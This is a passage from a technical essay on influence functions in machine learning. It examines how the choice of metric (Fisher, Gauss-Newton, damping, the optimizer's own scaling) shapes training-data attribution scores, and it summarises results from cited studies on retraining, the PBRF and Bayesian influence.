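The part with $\nabla^2p/p$ averages to zero for the same reason. What remains is $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$, with $F$ the Fisher matrix for this input.

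Picozzi checked the approximation in real models by making small changes to activations, for which the derivation is the same. Across 99 combinations of model, layer depth and prompt, the ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. So the formula works for small steps, but this check doesn't test whether the KL divergence is the right measure of change.

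### A coin in two coordinate systems

For a distribution over finitely many outcomes, a change that adds $u_a$ to the probability $p_a$ of each outcome $a$ has squared Fisher length $\sum_a u_a^2/p_a$. If a coin lands heads with probability $p$, adding $u$ to the chance of heads takes $u$ from the chance of tails. The squared length is therefore

$$\frac{u^2}{p}+\frac{u^2}{1-p}=\frac{u^2}{p(1-p)} ,$$

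and the Fisher value is $1/(p(1-p))$. Classifiers usually produce log-odds instead, $s=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Because $ds/dp=1/(p(1-p))$, the rule for metrics gives a Fisher value of $p(1-p)$ in this coordinate. The table follows a step that adds 0.001 to the chance of heads.

| | At $p=0.5$ | At $p=0.98$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher value in $p$ | 4 | 51.0 |
| Fisher value in log-odds | 0.25 | 0.0196 |
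| Size of the step in $p$ | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Size of the step in log-odds | 0.004 | 0.051 |
| Fisher length of the step, from either coordinate | 0.0020 | 0.0071 |

Suppose a coin's probability of heads, $p$, rises by 0.001. Under the Euclidean metric, the step from 0.98 is exactly as long as the step from 0.5 if we use $p$ as the coordinate, and about 13 times as long if we use log-odds. Under the Fisher metric, it is 3.6 times as long in either coordinate. It is longer because it reduces the chance of tails by a twentieth, from 2 to 1.9 percent, whereas the step from 0.5 reduces it by only one part in 500. Detecting the step from 0.98 would therefore take about a thirteenth as many tosses.

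### Chentsov's theorem

A sufficient statistic is a summary of the data that keeps all the information in the data about which distribution produced them. For ten tosses of a coin, the number of heads is sufficient, because the order of the tosses gives no further information about the coin's bias. Formally, given the summary, the remaining detail has the same distribution whichever member of the family of distributions produced the data.

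Dowty (2017), in *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families*, states the original theorem as follows. If a metric is defined on every family of distributions over a finite set of outcomes, and no sufficient statistic changes any length, then the metric is the Fisher metric, up to a constant factor. The theorem also requires the metric to vary continuously. *The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric* (2013) points out that Chentsov considered only distributions in which every outcome has positive probability, since the Fisher formula divides by the probabilities.

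The coin shows why the condition is so restrictive. Suppose we roll a fair 49-sided die whenever the coin with $p=0.98$ lands heads, and record the number. The number adds no information about $p$, so the heads-or-tails result alone is a sufficient statistic, and lengths must be the same with and without the die. With the die there are 50 outcomes, each with probability $1/50$. These outcomes are interchangeable, so the squared length of a change must be a constant times the sum of the squared changes in probability. Adding 0.001 to the chance of heads adds $0.001/49$ to each of the 49 heads outcomes and subtracts 0.001 from tails, so the sum is $1.02\times10^{-6}$.

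The same construction works for a fair coin, with a 25-sided die for heads and another for tails. This also gives 50 equally likely outcomes, so the constant is the same. The squared changes now add up to $50\times(0.001/25)^2=8\times10^{-8}$. The ratio of the two squared lengths is 12.8, which matches the ratio of 51.0 to 4 in the table. The construction applies to any probabilities that are fractions and extends by continuity to all others, so only the overall constant is left to choose.

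Mathematicians have since extended the theorem, for example to continuous outcomes. Dowty notes that these general versions assume a single rule that covers a huge range of models, so one particular model could still have another natural metric that doesn't extend to the others. Dowty rules out such a metric for exponential families, using different invariance assumptions. For each input, a deep network's label distribution often belongs to an exponential family, but the distributions the network can produce as its weights vary generally do not form one.

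### From distributions to weights

Dowty's definition of a statistical model requires that different parameter values give different distributions and that every small parameter step changes the distribution to first order. Large networks violate both conditions. Chentsov's theorem gives a metric on the distributions, but pulling it back to the weights of such a network by the chain rule produces a matrix that assigns zero length to some directions in weight space.

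*A Geometric Modeling of Occam's Razor in Deep Learning* (2019) counts these lost directions as the zero eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix. Their number equals the number of weights minus the number of independent ways small weight changes can alter the predictions. *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds* (2025) therefore calls a network's Fisher matrix a degenerate metric tensor. According to *Dead Directions* (2026), information geometry assumes a well-defined metric, so it offers little insight into the weight settings where the matrix loses rank. Another field, singular learning theory, studies those settings.

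Damping adds a second metric, which Chentsov's theorem does not provide. Picozzi measured how damped steps change when the activations are described in new coordinates. With a correctly transformed damping matrix, the step's direction matched the original to within $10^{-12}$. Resetting that matrix to the identity changed the direction substantially.

Roy, Miani and colleagues propose accepting the degenerate matrix instead in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (2024). For squared error, they measure a small weight change by the sum of the squared changes in the network's outputs on the training inputs. The matrix that gives this measure is the Gauss-Newton matrix, apart from a factor of $N$. Two weight settings are at distance zero exactly when they are connected by a continuous path along which no training output changes, and they treat all such settings as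 one point. They call moves along such a path reparameterizations, although the weights change and the coordinates stay the same.

In the two-layer network with one weight per layer, the settings $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$ are at distance zero, but their matrices differ. For the input 1 they are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0.01&1\\1&100\end{pmatrix}.$$

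An increase of 0.1 in the second weight therefore has length 0.1 at the first setting and 1 at the second, which matches the change in the output. The damping term $\lambda I$ would add the same amount to the squared length at both settings.

Roy and colleagues tested the idea on Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many plausible weight settings. The standard Laplace approximation draws those settings from a normal distribution whose covariance is the inverse of the damped Gauss-Newton matrix. In directions where the matrix is zero, only the damping limits the spread, so the samples spread widely. A long straight step in such a direction can still change the outputs, because the matrix guarantees that they stay the same only to first order. On handwritten digits, the Laplace approximation reached 14.6 percent accuracy. A random walk that avoids those directions, taking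 many small steps and recomputing the matrix as it goes, reached 98.7 percent. On CIFAR-10 images, the two methods reached 71.7 and 90.5 percent.

These results support treating the zero-length directions as a real feature of the network, as long as the steps are small. But influence scores still need damping or a generalized inverse, and the degenerate metric assigns zero distance between two networks that agree on the training inputs, even if they disagree elsewhere.

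### Which inputs, and which outputs?

A network produces a separate distribution for each input, and someone has to decide how much each input counts. *An Extended Čencov-Campbell Characterization of Conditional Information Geometry* (Lebanon, 2012) extends Chentsov's theorem to such models. *On the Fisher Metric of Conditional Probability Polytopes* (Montúfar, Rauh and Ay, 2014) derives a metric for these models in three ways. All three derivations add up the squared Fisher lengths for each input, but they scale the terms differently. One weights each input by its frequency, which the user has to specify.

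That frequency can decide which of two changes is larger. Suppose one weight affects only the predictions on English text and another affects only those on code, with equal strength. If 90 percent of the inputs are English, the Fisher matrix is proportional to $\mathrm{diag}(0.9,0.1)$, and a step in the English weight is three times as long as an equal step in the code weight. If 90 percent are code, the ratio reverses. Kunstner and colleagues explain that the Fisher matrix in classical statistics uses the true distribution of inputs. That distribution is usually unknown, so machine learning researchers use the training inputs. In model editing, too, the text used to compute the matrix affects what an edit preserves.

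The metric also depends on which outcomes we count as distinct. Suppose a language model gives the next word "large" a probability of 0.2, and "big" and "small" 0.4 each. Moving 0.01 of probability from "large" to "big" has the same Fisher length as moving it from "large" to "small", although only the second move changes the meaning much. The calculation with the dice relied on this same property, that outcomes are interchangeable. If we count "large" and "big" as one outcome, the first move has length zero and the second becomes shorter. *Information geometry and sufficient statistics* (2012) proves in a general form that discarding information about the outcome never increases a Fisher length.

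Someone who wants the metric to reflect what the outcomes mean could use the Wasserstein metric, which Surace and colleagues mention as another popular metric on distributions. The Wasserstein metric measures how far probability has to move, so it needs a distance between outcomes. Chentsov's theorem excludes it because a sufficient statistic can merge or relabel outcomes without regard to that distance. The theorem is therefore a reason to prefer the Fisher metric only for people who accept that the outcomes' identity doesn't matter.

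### Sampled labels or observed labels

The coin example also shows that the empirical Fisher, computed from observed labels, agrees with the true Fisher when the model's probabilities match the label frequencies in the data. Suppose a model gives a label a probability of 0.98. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the log-odds is 0.02 if the label occurs and $-0.98$ if it doesn't. Averaging the squares of these derivatives, weighted by the model's probabilities, gives the true Fisher value, 0.0196. If the label also occurs in 98 percent of similar cases in the data, the empirical Fisher is the same. If it occurs in 90 percent, the empirical value is 0.096, about five times the true value. If it occurs in every case, the empirical value is 0.0004, or 1/49 of the true value.

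In 2019, Kunstner and colleagues gave two conditions for the empirical Fisher to match the Hessian at the minimum of the loss. The model must be able to represent the true distribution of labels, and there must be enough data, relative to the model's capacity, to recover that distribution. Large networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly tend not to meet the second condition. Their gradients on individual examples are close to zero, and so is the empirical Fisher, while the Hessian generally isn't. High accuracy doesn't guarantee a match either. In logistic regression, Kunstner and colleagues found a poor match for models with at least 85 percent accuracy and a good one for a model with 73 percent. They also note that using the empirical Fisher saves little computation, because an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher takes just as much when one label per example is sampled from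 the model.

van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, measured how much this matters for elastic weight consolidation. This method trains a network on a new task while adding the penalty

$$\frac\lambda2\sum_i F_{ii}\,(\theta_i-\hat\theta_i)^2 ,$$

where $\hat\theta$ are the weights after the old tasks, $F_{ii}$ are the diagonal entries of the Fisher matrix on the old data, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. van de Ven compared five ways of computing these entries, each at its best $\lambda$, on five image classification tasks learned one after another.

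| Way of computing the Fisher entries | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 images (%) |
|---|---|
| Exact, all old data | 84.91 |
| Exact, 500 old examples | 84.57 |
| One sampled label per example | 83.77 |
| Observed labels (empirical Fisher) | 83.28 |
| Observed labels, gradients summed over a batch before squaring | 83.38 |
| No penalty | 69.53 |

van de Ven concludes that exact computation is substantially better. The evidence for this is modest, since its lead over the empirical Fisher is 1.6 points and each figure has a standard error of about 0.7. Any version of the penalty was worth at least 13 points. On an easier digit task, four of the five versions reached 99.1 percent and the fifth 98.9. But the best $\lambda$ for the batched version was orders of magnitude larger than for the exact one. A researcher who copies $\lambda$ from a paper that computed the Fisher differently could therefore get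 much worse results.

In data attribution, one check found almost no difference between the empirical Fisher and the true Fisher. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used influence functions with the empirical Fisher to find the training sentences behind a language model's grammatical preferences. For one phenomenon, the agreement between words like "this" and the nouns that follow, they compared the rankings from the two Fishers on a sample of 500,000 sentences. The rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.998, and their top 60,000 sentences overlapped by 97 percent.

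This is reassuring for that study, which relies on large groups of highly ranked sentences. It is weaker evidence about the top ten or hundred, because 60,000 sentences are 12 percent of the sample. The kind of model may also have contributed to the result. The next word in ordinary text is hard to predict, so a language model that hasn't memorized its training data may match the distribution of labels better than an image classifier that fits every label.

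Even the true Fisher matrix differs from the Hessian in the original influence formula. Lev and Wilson's *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function* (2024) bounds the resulting error in the estimated weights after one example is removed. Part of the bound comes from the residual, the term of the Hessian that the Fisher matrix leaves out. The bound assumes that the loss on every example is strongly convex, so it doesn't cover deep networks. But multiplying a vector by the Fisher matrix takes about three evaluations of the model, compared with four for the Hessian. The published version, *Influence Estimation in Statistical Models Using the Fisher Information Matrix* (2026), compares the accuracy of Fisher-based and Hessian-based estimates as the amount of data grows, and reports accurate results in simulations.

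### A parallel in neuroscience

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they propose that the brain learns by following a gradient. Surace and colleagues argue that such a theory is incomplete without a metric, because the same cost function gives a different learning rule for each metric. They accept that Chentsov's theorem gives the Fisher metric special status in statistics, but see no clear reason why natural selection would favor it. A metric based on energy use might be more plausible. For example, raising the probability that a synapse releases its transmitter from 0.9 to 1.0 may take more energy than raising it from 0.5 to 0.6. We also can't infer from the theorem how a given artificial network learned, since most optimizers don't use the Fisher metric.

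## What question does an influence score answer under each geometry?

An influence score predicts how a query would change if one training example had counted for less. Counting for less could mean retraining from scratch without the example, resuming training without it, or adjusting the finished weights while holding the model's other predictions steady. These lead to different matrices $M$ in $q^\top M^{-1}g$, so two scores for the same example may differ and both be accurate, because they predict the effects of different changes.

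### Retraining without the example

Leave-one-out retraining measures how the model's result on the query changes when the model is trained again from the start without one example. The score with the exact, undamped Hessian estimates this change under two conditions. Training must reach the single minimum of a strongly convex loss, as the derivation assumes, and the example must carry little enough weight for a linear approximation to hold. Under the first condition, the starting point and the optimizer make no difference, because every run on the same data ends at the same weights.

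The influence formula can be a close approximation, as estimating a mean shows. Suppose a model has one weight $\theta$ and its loss on example $i$ of $N$ is $\tfrac12(\theta-y_i)^2$. The best weight $\theta^\star$ is the mean of the $y_i$, and the Hessian is 1. The formula predicts that removing example $m$ moves the weight by $(\theta^\star-y_m)/N$. The weight actually moves by $(\theta^\star-y_m)/(N-1)$, which is 11 percent larger with ten examples and 0.1 percent larger with a thousand.

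Bae and colleagues tested how much these assumptions matter by comparing predicted changes in test loss with the results of retraining. The correlation was 0.999 for a logistic regression with a small penalty on the weights and 0.03 for a multilayer perceptron, a basic kind of neural network.

### Adjusting the finished weights

Bae and colleagues then looked for a hypothetical that the scores do estimate well, and proposed the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let $\theta^s$ be the weights at which training stopped, whether or not they are at a minimum. The PBRF is the weight setting that minimizes

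$$\frac1N\sum_i D_i\big(f(x_i,\theta),\,f(x_i,\theta^s)\big)\;-\;\epsilon\,\ell_m(\theta)\;+\;\frac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2 .$$

The first term penalizes changes in the network's outputs on the training data. It uses the Bregman divergence, which is the height of the loss above its tangent at the old outputs. If $\mathcal L(u,y_i)$ is the loss for outputs $u$ and label $y_i$, and $u^s$ are the old outputs, then

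$$D_i(u,u^s)=\mathcal L(u,y_i)-\mathcal L(u^s,y_i)-\nabla_u\mathcal L(u^s,y_i)^\top(u-u^s).$$

For a loss that is convex in the outputs, $D_i$ is never negative, and it is zero when the outputs stay the same. With cross-entropy loss, it is the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. With squared error, it is proportional to the squared change in the output. Minimizing this term amounts to training on the model's own predictions instead of the original labels, so training for longer does not by itself reduce it.

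The second term raises the loss on example $m$, which undoes some of what the model learned from it. $\epsilon$ is how much the example is downweighted, and $\epsilon=1/N$ corresponds to removing it. The third term penalizes changes to the network's weights.

The damped Gauss-Newton score follows from this objective in a few lines. Let $\delta=\theta-\theta^s$ be small. The outputs on example $i$ change by about $J_i\delta$. Since $D_i$ has zero value and zero slope at the old outputs, its leading term is $\tfrac12\delta^\top J_i^\top A_iJ_i\delta$, and averaging over the examples gives $\tfrac12\delta^\top G\delta$. The loss on example $m$ changes by about $g^\top\delta$. Apart from a constant, the objective becomes

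$$\tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta-\epsilon\,g^\top\delta+\tfrac\lambda2\,\delta^\top\delta ,$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$(G+\lambda I)\,\delta=\epsilon\,g,\qquad\text{so the query changes by}\qquad q^\top\delta=\epsilon\,q^\top(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g .$$

The Gauss-Newton matrix comes from the penalty on outputs, and the damping comes from the penalty on weights. This derivation does not require the training objective to be convex or the weights to be at a minimum.

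The first two terms of the PBRF depend only on the network's outputs, so they are the same in all coordinates. The third term, which comes from damping, is a squared Euclidean distance between weight vectors, so it changes with the coordinates. Damping therefore builds a coordinate-dependent preference into the hypothetical itself, and a more exact calculation can't remove it.

Suppose the two-layer network with one weight per layer has one training example, with input 1 and loss $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$, and let $\lambda=1$. When the network's weights are $(1,1)$, downweighting the example by $\epsilon$ moves the output away from the label by $0.67\,\epsilon$ times the current error, by the formula above. When they are $(10,0.1)$, the output moves by $0.99\,\epsilon$ times the error. The function and the example are the same in both cases, but in the second a smaller movement of one weight is enough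 to produce the same change in output, so the penalty limits that change less.

Changing the damping strength also changes the hypothetical. Koh and Liang reported that LiSSA, an iterative method for computing $H^{-1}g$, gave more accurate results than the conjugate gradient method. Bae and colleagues traced the difference to the software, which used a different damping strength for each method.

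### How large is the gap?

Bae and colleagues divided the gap between retraining and influence scores into five parts by changing one thing at a time. Their baseline was retraining from the original initialization without the example. They then changed the hypothetical in three steps, first starting from the finished weights, then adding the weight penalty, and then replacing the training loss with the Bregman term, which gives the PBRF. The other two parts are approximation errors, one from linearizing the PBRF and one from solving the resulting equations approximately.

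For each part, they measured how far the outputs on the training data moved, averaged over 20 removed examples. The rows of the table use different outputs, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Model and data | Starting from finished weights | Weight penalty | Bregman term | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
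| Multilayer perceptron, clothing images | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, handwritten digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Autoencoder, handwritten digits | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| Small language model, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

Changing the hypothetical accounts for nearly all of the gap. The weight penalty alone contributes a substantial part of it in the larger models, even though $\lambda$ was only 0.01 for the language model and 0.001 for the others. Raising $\lambda$ reduces the two approximation errors but widens the gap due to the penalty, so the score more accurately estimates a quantity that is further from the result of retraining.

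The same pattern appeared in predictions of test loss. Across five networks trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation of influence scores with the PBRF ranged from 0.52 to 0.99, while their rank correlation with the results of retraining from scratch ranged from $-0.08$ to $0.12$.

Using the Hessian instead of the Gauss-Newton matrix did not help. On four small tasks, Hessian scores had rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 with the PBRF and $-0.24$ to $0.32$ with retraining from scratch. Gauss-Newton scores had correlations of 0.91 to 0.94 with the PBRF, as expected from the derivation.

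Part of the gap comes from a flaw in the retraining comparison. If training stopped early, resuming it without one example mostly measures the effect of training for longer. Bae and colleagues tested this by resuming twice, once with the example and once without, and taking the difference. On the same four tasks, the rank correlation between this difference and influence scores was 0.52 to 0.75, compared with $-0.14$ to 0.57 for resuming only once.

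Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately answer a different question from the usual one, contrary to earlier critics' argument that they are fragile. The close match with the PBRF supports the claim of accuracy, but it doesn't show that the PBRF is the right question, since they designed it to match what the formula computes. The PBRF does suit some purposes, such as finding mislabeled data. When they gave random labels to a tenth of a set of digit images, over 80 percent of the wrong labels were among the fifth of the images with the highest influence on their own loss. The PBRF is weak evidence for a claim that a model would never have learned a fact without a certain document, because that claim is about retraining.

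### Following the training run

Another approach is to take the geometry from training itself. Unrolled differentiation treats the whole training run as one long calculation and differentiates the final weights with respect to the weight on one example. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write this derivative as a rule that one can apply alongside training. Suppose stochastic gradient descent uses batches of $B$ examples and learning rate $\eta$. Let $r_t$ be the derivative of the weights at step $t$ with respect to $\epsilon$, scaled as before so that $\epsilon=1/N$ removes the example. Then

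$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta H_t)\,r_t+\frac{\eta N}{B}\,b_t\,g_t ,$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian on the current batch, $g_t$ is the example's current gradient, and $b_t$ is 1 if the example is in the batch and 0 otherwise. Each appearance of the example adds a new push to the weights, and the curvature at later steps shrinks or amplifies the earlier pushes.

This approach needs neither a convex objective nor a finished run, but it takes a lot of computation because it must follow the whole run. SOURCE, which Bae, Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024, approximates the derivative from several checkpoints saved during training. MAGIC, a 2025 method by Ilyas and Engstrom, is designed to compute a nearly exact derivative of a single run.

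A simplified case shows how training supplies a metric. Suppose an optimizer steps along $-P^{-1}\nabla L$ for some fixed positive-definite matrix $P$, uses all the data at every step, and stays close enough to a minimum that $H$ and $g$ barely change. The rule becomes

$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta P^{-1}H)\,r_t+\eta P^{-1}g,\qquad r_0=0 .$$

After one step, $r_1=\eta P^{-1}g$, so the score is proportional to $q^\top P^{-1}g$, which depends on the optimizer's metric $P$. If the learning rate is small enough for training to settle, $r$ eventually stops changing, which requires $Hr=g$. If $H$ has an inverse, the score is $q^\top H^{-1}g$, which doesn't depend on $P$.

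The two-weight example with examples A and B shows the change from one result to the other. Ordinary gradient descent has $P=I$ in the stored coordinates, and with $\eta=0.1$ the scores change as follows.

| Steps | A, with $a$ stored as $a$ | B, with $a$ stored as $a$ | A, with $a$ stored as $10a$ | B, with $a$ stored as $10a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.002 | 0.100 |
| 6 | 0.477 | 0.469 | 0.012 | 0.469 |
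| 7 | 0.486 | 0.522 | 0.014 | 0.522 |
| Long run | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the original units, A matters more for the first six steps and B from the seventh onward. The early scores depend on the units, as damped scores do, but the dependence is better justified here because gradient descent on $10a$ is a different training run from gradient descent on $a$, and the scores correctly describe each run.

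A short training run also resembles damping. Along a direction with curvature $s$, gradient descent for $T$ steps multiplies the example's gradient by $\big(1-(1-\eta s)^T\big)/s$. This is close to $1/s$ when the curvature is large and to $\eta T$ when it is small, much like the factor $1/(s+\lambda)$ with $\lambda=1/(\eta T)$. Bae and colleagues therefore suggest reading damping as a limit on how many steps the model takes in response to the change. LiSSA sums the same kind of series, so stopping it early adds damping the user didn't choose.

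When $H$ has no inverse, the score can depend on the optimizer's metric even in the long run. Many vectors then satisfy $Hr=g$, if any do, and the rule above converges to the shortest of them under $P$. In the earlier example, two features always appeared together in training, and the score for a query with only one of them depended on the units. The right units are therefore the ones in which gradient descent ran. We can find them in the record of the training run, but not in the training data. For real networks, the choice is less clear because the scaling and the curvature both change during training.

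### Should the score match the optimizer?

Scores that use the optimizer's scaling build on the one-step formula. LESS, for example, a 2024 method, uses Adam's scaling to choose examples for fine-tuning a language model. *OptiSelect* (Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi, 2026) reports that LESS chose better data for models trained with Adam than scores based on plain gradient descent did. This suggests scoring examples with the geometry of the optimizer used for training.

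Fan and colleagues tested the rule by training language models with 124 million and 720 million weights. They used five optimizers:

- AdamW, the standard version of Adam.
- AdEMAMix, which adds a slower running average of gradients.
- Sophia, which divides by estimated curvature.
- Lion, which keeps only the signs of an averaged gradient.
- D-Muon, a version of Muon, which makes the singular values of each weight matrix's update roughly equal.

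At every step they drew twice as many text sequences as they needed, scored them all, and trained on half, favoring those with high scores. The main part of the score was the dot product between a sequence's rescaled gradient and the gradient on a fixed sample from five benchmarks. A second part lowered the scores of sequences that resembled others in the batch. They replaced the Hessian in this second part with the identity matrix, so it used the Euclidean metric whichever optimizer they trained with.

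With each optimizer's own scaling, selection in the larger models lowered the loss on the benchmark tasks by 0.104 for AdamW, 0.096 for AdEMAMix, 0.049 for D-Muon and 0.023 for Sophia. Lion's loss rose by 0.004. In the smaller models, AdEMAMix and AdamW again improved the most, and D-Muon did slightly worse with selection than without it.

They then trained with one optimizer while scoring with another's scaling. AdamW's scaling gave the best results whether AdamW or D-Muon did the training. With D-Muon, it was best by a clear margin, and even unscaled gradients beat the score meant to match Muon.

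This counts against always matching the optimizer. If the best score were the one that most closely approximates the next update, Muon's scaling should have performed best when the model was trained with Muon. The evidence is limited because Fan and colleagues ran each setting with a single random seed and scored with a stand-in for Muon's scaling that takes less compute. The stand-in is affected by differences between sequences that don't affect the ideal one-step score for Muon. A more faithful score might do better or worse.

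The result is weaker evidence about attribution, because a score can be good for selecting data without describing how each example affected the model. Fan and colleagues show that the expected gain from one step of selection grows with the spread of the scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the top half averages 0.80 standard deviations above the mean, so selection gains little when the scores hardly vary.

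Under Lion, correct influence scores can be almost the same for every example. Suppose that for one weight, Lion adds 0.9 times a running average of past gradients to 0.1 times the new gradient, then moves the weight by a fixed amount according to the sign of the sum. If the running average is 1, the new gradient has to be below $-9$ to change the sign. Most examples therefore don't immediately change that weight's update. A score of zero is correct for them, but it is useless for choosing data. The linear version of the score that Fan and colleagues used for Lion varies more between examples but doesn't describe the exact step.

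Selection is also tested differently from attribution. It succeeds if the chosen half is better on average, and testing this does not require removing individual examples to check their scores. Selection predicts an example's effect from the current weights, while attribution explains a finished model, after thousands of later steps have changed each example's effect. Fan and colleagues found that selection helped when they compared runs with equal numbers of training tokens (pieces of text), but fell behind ordinary training for all five optimizers when they also counted the tokens read and discarded during selection.

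### Many possible training runs

Unrolled differentiation follows a single training run with a fixed initialization and batch order. Another run on the same data would usually end at different weights. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore consider the distribution over finished models that training on a dataset produces, and define attribution as predicting how that distribution changes when an example is removed from the dataset.

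The answer then depends on whether one compares two distributions by their means, their variances, or the Wasserstein distance between them. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one example shifted the average prediction the most. Removing its neighbor shifted the average only modestly, but it made the predictions vary much more between runs and produced the largest Wasserstein distance. On handwritten digits, they used influence functions to find examples that affect the variance of the model's outputs but hardly affect the mean, and retraining confirmed these effects.

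This view offers another explanation for the poor match between influence scores and leave-one-out retraining. Removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution of finished models, so the difference between two runs is mostly noise. Bae and colleagues reduced this noise by reusing the initialization and most of the batch order, but they compared single runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that common attribution methods approximate the distribution of retrained models well. Both explanations can be true, since averaging over many runs would remove the noise but not the effect of the weight penalty.

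They also prove a result about what influence functions approximate when the loss has many minima. The theorem follows stochastic gradient descent with a suitably shrinking learning rate, in runs that reach a local minimum. It does not assume convexity, but it does assume that the example's gradient lies in the range of the Hessian and that training settles quickly enough near the minima. As training continues, the unrolled derivative approaches

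$$H^+g+n,\qquad Hn=0 ,$$

where $H^+$ is the Moore–Penrose inverse. The first part is an influence function at whichever minimum the run reached. The second part, $n$, is a movement along flat directions. It depends on the history of the run and may never settle. Influence functions leave it out.

One can therefore approximate a sample of models retrained without an example by taking a sample of ordinary trained models and shifting each by $\frac1N H^+g$, with $H$ and $g$ computed at that model's own weights. In a regression on the strength of concrete, predictions from influence functions and from unrolled differentiation reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. The gradient of the query had almost no component in the flat directions, so leaving out $n$ made little difference. This suggests that $n$ can also be left out for other queries that resemble the training data, as the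 queries in that task did. A query unlike anything in training can have a larger component in the flat directions, and its influence scores then depend on the history of the training run.

A second theorem replaces the training run with a Boltzmann distribution, which gives weight settings a higher probability the lower their loss. Removing an example changes this distribution. Mlodozeniec and colleagues ask which small shift of the weights best turns the old distribution into the new one as the probability concentrates on the minima. Measured by KL divergence, which does not depend on the coordinates, no shift does better than the influence function. But to leading order, the best shifts $r$ are those that minimize $\tfrac12 r^\top Hr-g^\top r$, and every solution of $Hr=g$ does so. The theorem therefore supports influence functions but does not single out the Euclidean choice among those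 solutions.

### Replacing the inverse with a covariance

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, also work with a distribution over weights, but they never compute a Hessian. Give example $i$ the weight $\beta_i$ and consider weight settings with probability proportional to $\exp(-\sum_i\beta_i\ell_i(\theta))$. The average of a query $\phi$ over this distribution is

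$$\mathbb E[\phi]=\frac{\int\phi(\theta)\,e^{-\sum_i\beta_i\ell_i(\theta)}\,d\theta}{\int e^{-\sum_i\beta_i\ell_i(\theta)}\,d\theta}.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\beta_i$ gives $-\mathbb E[\phi\,\ell_i]+\mathbb E[\phi]\,\mathbb E[\ell_i]$. This negative covariance of $\phi$ and $\ell_i$ is the Bayesian influence function. A training example is helpful if weight settings that do well on it also tend to do well on the query.

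A covariance between two losses is the same in all coordinates if the distribution over models is the same, so the method seems to need no metric. But sampling from all possible weight settings is impractical for a large network, and users want to know about the one they trained. Kreer and colleagues therefore keep the samples near the trained weights $\theta^\star$ by using the distribution

$$p(\theta)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(-\sum_i\ell_i(\theta)-\frac\gamma2\|\theta-\theta^\star\|^2\Big).$$

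The added term contains a Euclidean distance. To see its effect, suppose the total loss is quadratic near a minimum, so that it rises by $\tfrac N2\delta^\top H\delta$ for a change $\delta$. The samples then follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix $(NH+\gamma I)^{-1}$. If the losses on the query and the training example change by about $q^\top\delta$ and $g^\top\delta$, their covariance is

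$$q^\top(NH+\gamma I)^{-1}g=\frac1N\,q^\top\Big(H+\frac\gamma N I\Big)^{-1}g .$$

This is the damped influence score for removing the example, with $\lambda=\gamma/N$. In the two-weight example, A overtakes B once $\gamma$ exceeds $2N$ if $a$ is in its original units, but never does if $a$ is stored as $10a$. Using the covariance avoids inverting a matrix, but the user still chooses a metric by choosing the term that keeps the samples close.

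The two methods differ once the losses curve. The next term in the covariance is

$$\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}\!\big(H_\phi\,\Sigma\,H_i\,\Sigma\big),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the samples and $H_\phi$ and $H_i$ are the Hessians of the two losses. An example that the model fits perfectly has zero gradient, so its ordinary influence score is zero. Its Bayesian influence can still be positive or negative, because moving away from the trained weights would change its loss.

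Kreer and colleagues drew the samples by taking small gradient steps and adding random noise. They compared the results with EK-FAC, which approximates the inverse of the Gauss-Newton matrix. For an image classifier, the two methods ranked the same training image as most influential for three of four query images. Kreer and colleagues then retrained a small network on random subsets of CIFAR-10 images and measured the linear datamodelling score (LDS), the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses of the retrained networks. Bayesian influence scored slightly higher than EK-FAC with small sets of training examples and slightly lower with large ones, but the scores varied considerably between random seeds.

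The two scores agree more closely than the quadratic formula predicts. Kreer and colleagues replace $N$ with an adjustable number, which they set to 200 for the CIFAR-10 test. They set $\gamma$ to 10,000, which corresponds to $\lambda=50$. For EK-FAC they used a damping of $10^{-8}$. With such different values, the two scores should match only if the relevant curvature is well above 50 or if the quadratic approximation fails.

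The methods scored differently when Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights, on Wikipedia text. The LDS was 0.221 for EK-FAC, 0.198 for plain dot products between gradients and 0.110 for Bayesian influence, even after a wide search for good sampling settings. They attribute the low Bayesian score to the difficulty of sampling. The standard deviations were all above 0.1, and EK-FAC's small lead over the dot product suggests that curvature contributed little here.

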